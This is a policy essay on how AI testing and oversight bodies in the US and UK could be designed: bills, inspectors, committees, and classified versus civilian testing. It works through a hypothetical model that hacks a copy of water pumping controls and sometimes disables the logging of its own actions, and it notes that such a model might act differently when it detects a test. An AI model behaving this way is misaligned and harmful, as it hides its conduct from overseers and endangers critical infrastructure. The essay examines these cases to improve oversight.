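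According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three American proposals would each give civilian leadership legal force by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests | Distinctive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
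| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act does the most to address misalignment. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight.

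Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which developers will probably replace their models several times. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then be in control, which should help, but so far only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act and none has formally signed on to the other two bills.

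### Writing neglected risks into law

A statute could directly address which risks AISI works on by naming misalignment and societal harms. If an Act had listed bias among AISI's subjects, Peter Kyle would have needed Parliament's agreement to drop it. Ministers were reportedly planning to make AISI an arm's-length body by law when the Tony Blair Institute published *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), but AISI still has no statute.

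Broad categories of risk last fairly well, despite the common objection that a list of risks soon goes out of date. The headings in the British government's 2023 plans still cover the break-ins of summer 2026 and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Technical details age faster. De Mooy points out that current laws attach duties to a single model, while more and more of the danger comes from groups of AI agents that share tools and information. A law that required AISI to test "models" one at a time might miss that danger. Legislators could fix the categories and let the testers choose what to examine and how.

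A legal duty does not guarantee much effort, though, since an institute could satisfy it with one small study of bias a year. The required summaries would help, especially if they listed the money and staff devoted to each risk.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want a wider mandate for AISI, but mainly to make it less dependent on early access to American models. They propose that AISI support British firms that check AI systems for paying customers. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, could become the standard tool, and AISI could help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms. AISI would also work with the research agency ARIA to study how to verify compliance with AI agreements and how to identify and trace AI agents.

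The two authors acknowledge that ministers would have to decide to extend the remit of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Some of this work has begun. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help developers agree on safer practices, though it does not seek to impose them. AISI would still have useful work to do if the White House blocked new models again.

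The plan does less for neglected harms. A firm certified to check the AI in a power station has no particular reason to study how AI affects lonely teenagers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. AISI already funds outside alignment research, so following their advice strictly could narrow its work on misalignment.

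Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights would give much of the job to a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers discrimination, privacy and people's access to remedies, which have little or no place in AISI's agenda. A separate body could recruit people who understand hiring or policing. But it would need access to the models too, and subjects such as persuasion could end up covered by neither institution.

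### Inspectors and better-equipped committees

An inspector can examine secret work without making it public. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) supports a legal requirement for independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

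These monitors and auditors would watch the companies, but somebody would still need to oversee the testers. Britain has a precedent in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose inspectors, advised by a panel of technologists, examine how GCHQ uses its surveillance powers. The Prime Minister publishes the commissioner's annual report but can leave out sensitive parts. A similar inspector for AI could compare the scores of two companies' models and check that officials had applied the same threshold to both, without publishing either score.

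This gives another group of people access to the secrets, and it works only if the inspector can displease the government without reprisal. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's.

Hiring technical staff for a cleared legislative committee, such as the short-staffed ISC, would be a cheaper improvement. Ten specialists at £150,000 each would cost £1.5 million a year, about 2% of AISI's budget. In the United States, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees about serious incidents. They would then at least know when to ask questions, but the public would still learn very little.

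### One model under three designs

Suppose Harrow, the imagined developer, submits a new model for testing. In 30 of 100 runs the model takes over an accurate copy of a water company's pumping controls. In six of the 100 runs it also switches off the software that records its actions, without being asked to.

In a fully classified design, a security agency runs the test and reports only to people with clearance. In a fully civilian design, the testers rely on public knowledge and publish everything except details that would help an attacker. In a split design, the civilian body leads, the security agency supplies the copy of the pumping controls, and the law requires a public summary.

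| Who | Fully classified | Fully civilian | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | That the model is covered, and perhaps the hacking result | Both findings and the methods | Both findings, with attack details for cleared staff only |
| Minister | The hacking result, and the other finding if testers thought it worth reporting | Both findings, with more doubt about the hacking result | Both findings and any disagreement between the testers |
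| Cleared committee | Whatever the agency recorded, if members ask and ministers agree | Mostly the public report | The full secret report, with specialists to interpret it |
| Parliament | That testing takes place | Both findings, at a public hearing | How often the model switched off the recording, a general description of its hacking ability, and the decision |
| Public | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it | Both findings, without attack details | The same as Parliament |

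The classified design protects the water companies while they repair their systems. But testers who want to measure hacking may treat the missing recordings from six runs as a technical fault and restart those runs. If nobody writes down what happened, even a well-staffed committee cannot find out later.

Civilian testers would probably take more interest in the six runs, and Harrow's engineers could use the published methods to look for the cause. But civilian testers would be less able to test the pumping controls. Without secret information, they might build a copy of the controls that lacks a defence real companies use, and so warn of an attack that would fail. They could also miss an attack that would work.

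The split design looks best in the table, but in practice the security agency could insist on keeping secret that the model switched off the recording, because this happened during a classified test. The civilian testers would then need to repeat the experiment on an invented network with no secrets in it, much as AISI built simulated exercises after its own test went wrong.

Repeating the test takes a fair number of runs. If the model misbehaves in 6% of runs, there is about a 5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) that 50 new runs would show no misbehavior, and about a 0.2% chance that 100 runs would show none. This assumes the model behaves the same way on the invented network, which it may not if it detects the test.

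### Keeping companies and partners honest

Harrow might well prefer the classified design because it would keep an embarrassing finding out of the newspapers. If its cooperation is voluntary, it could respond to public summaries by lending its next model late or for only a few days. AISI does not seem to have lost access by being candid so far, but a legal right to access would be more dependable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain lacks this right and independent checks on companies' safety claims. But under such a right, engineers may speak less freely once their lawyers expect every conversation to have legal consequences.

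Splitting the body also takes more time, because two teams need the same model in the same few weeks and may repeat each other's work. Some repetition is worthwhile, since the second team might notice the recording software that the first team ignored. A second team also adds a security risk, because it gives attackers another place to attack. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

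Disputes between the two teams are the harder problem. When a civilian tester disagrees, a security agency can always reply that it knows something it cannot share. NIST accepted roughly that answer from the NSA for years.

Giving the civilian body the final decision would help only if it had security-cleared experts who could judge the agency's evidence. It would also need the right to disclose a disagreement with the agency, even if it could not give all its reasons. In Harrow's case, it might announce that it had advised against release and that the security agency had disagreed, so that MPs would know whom to question.

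Civilian warnings can reach legislators quickly. Andy Burnham read MPs two passages from the AISI directors' letter about self-improving AI the day after they sent it, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But Burnham chose to do this, and AISI would need a legal right to publish such a letter under a prime minister who preferred to keep it private.
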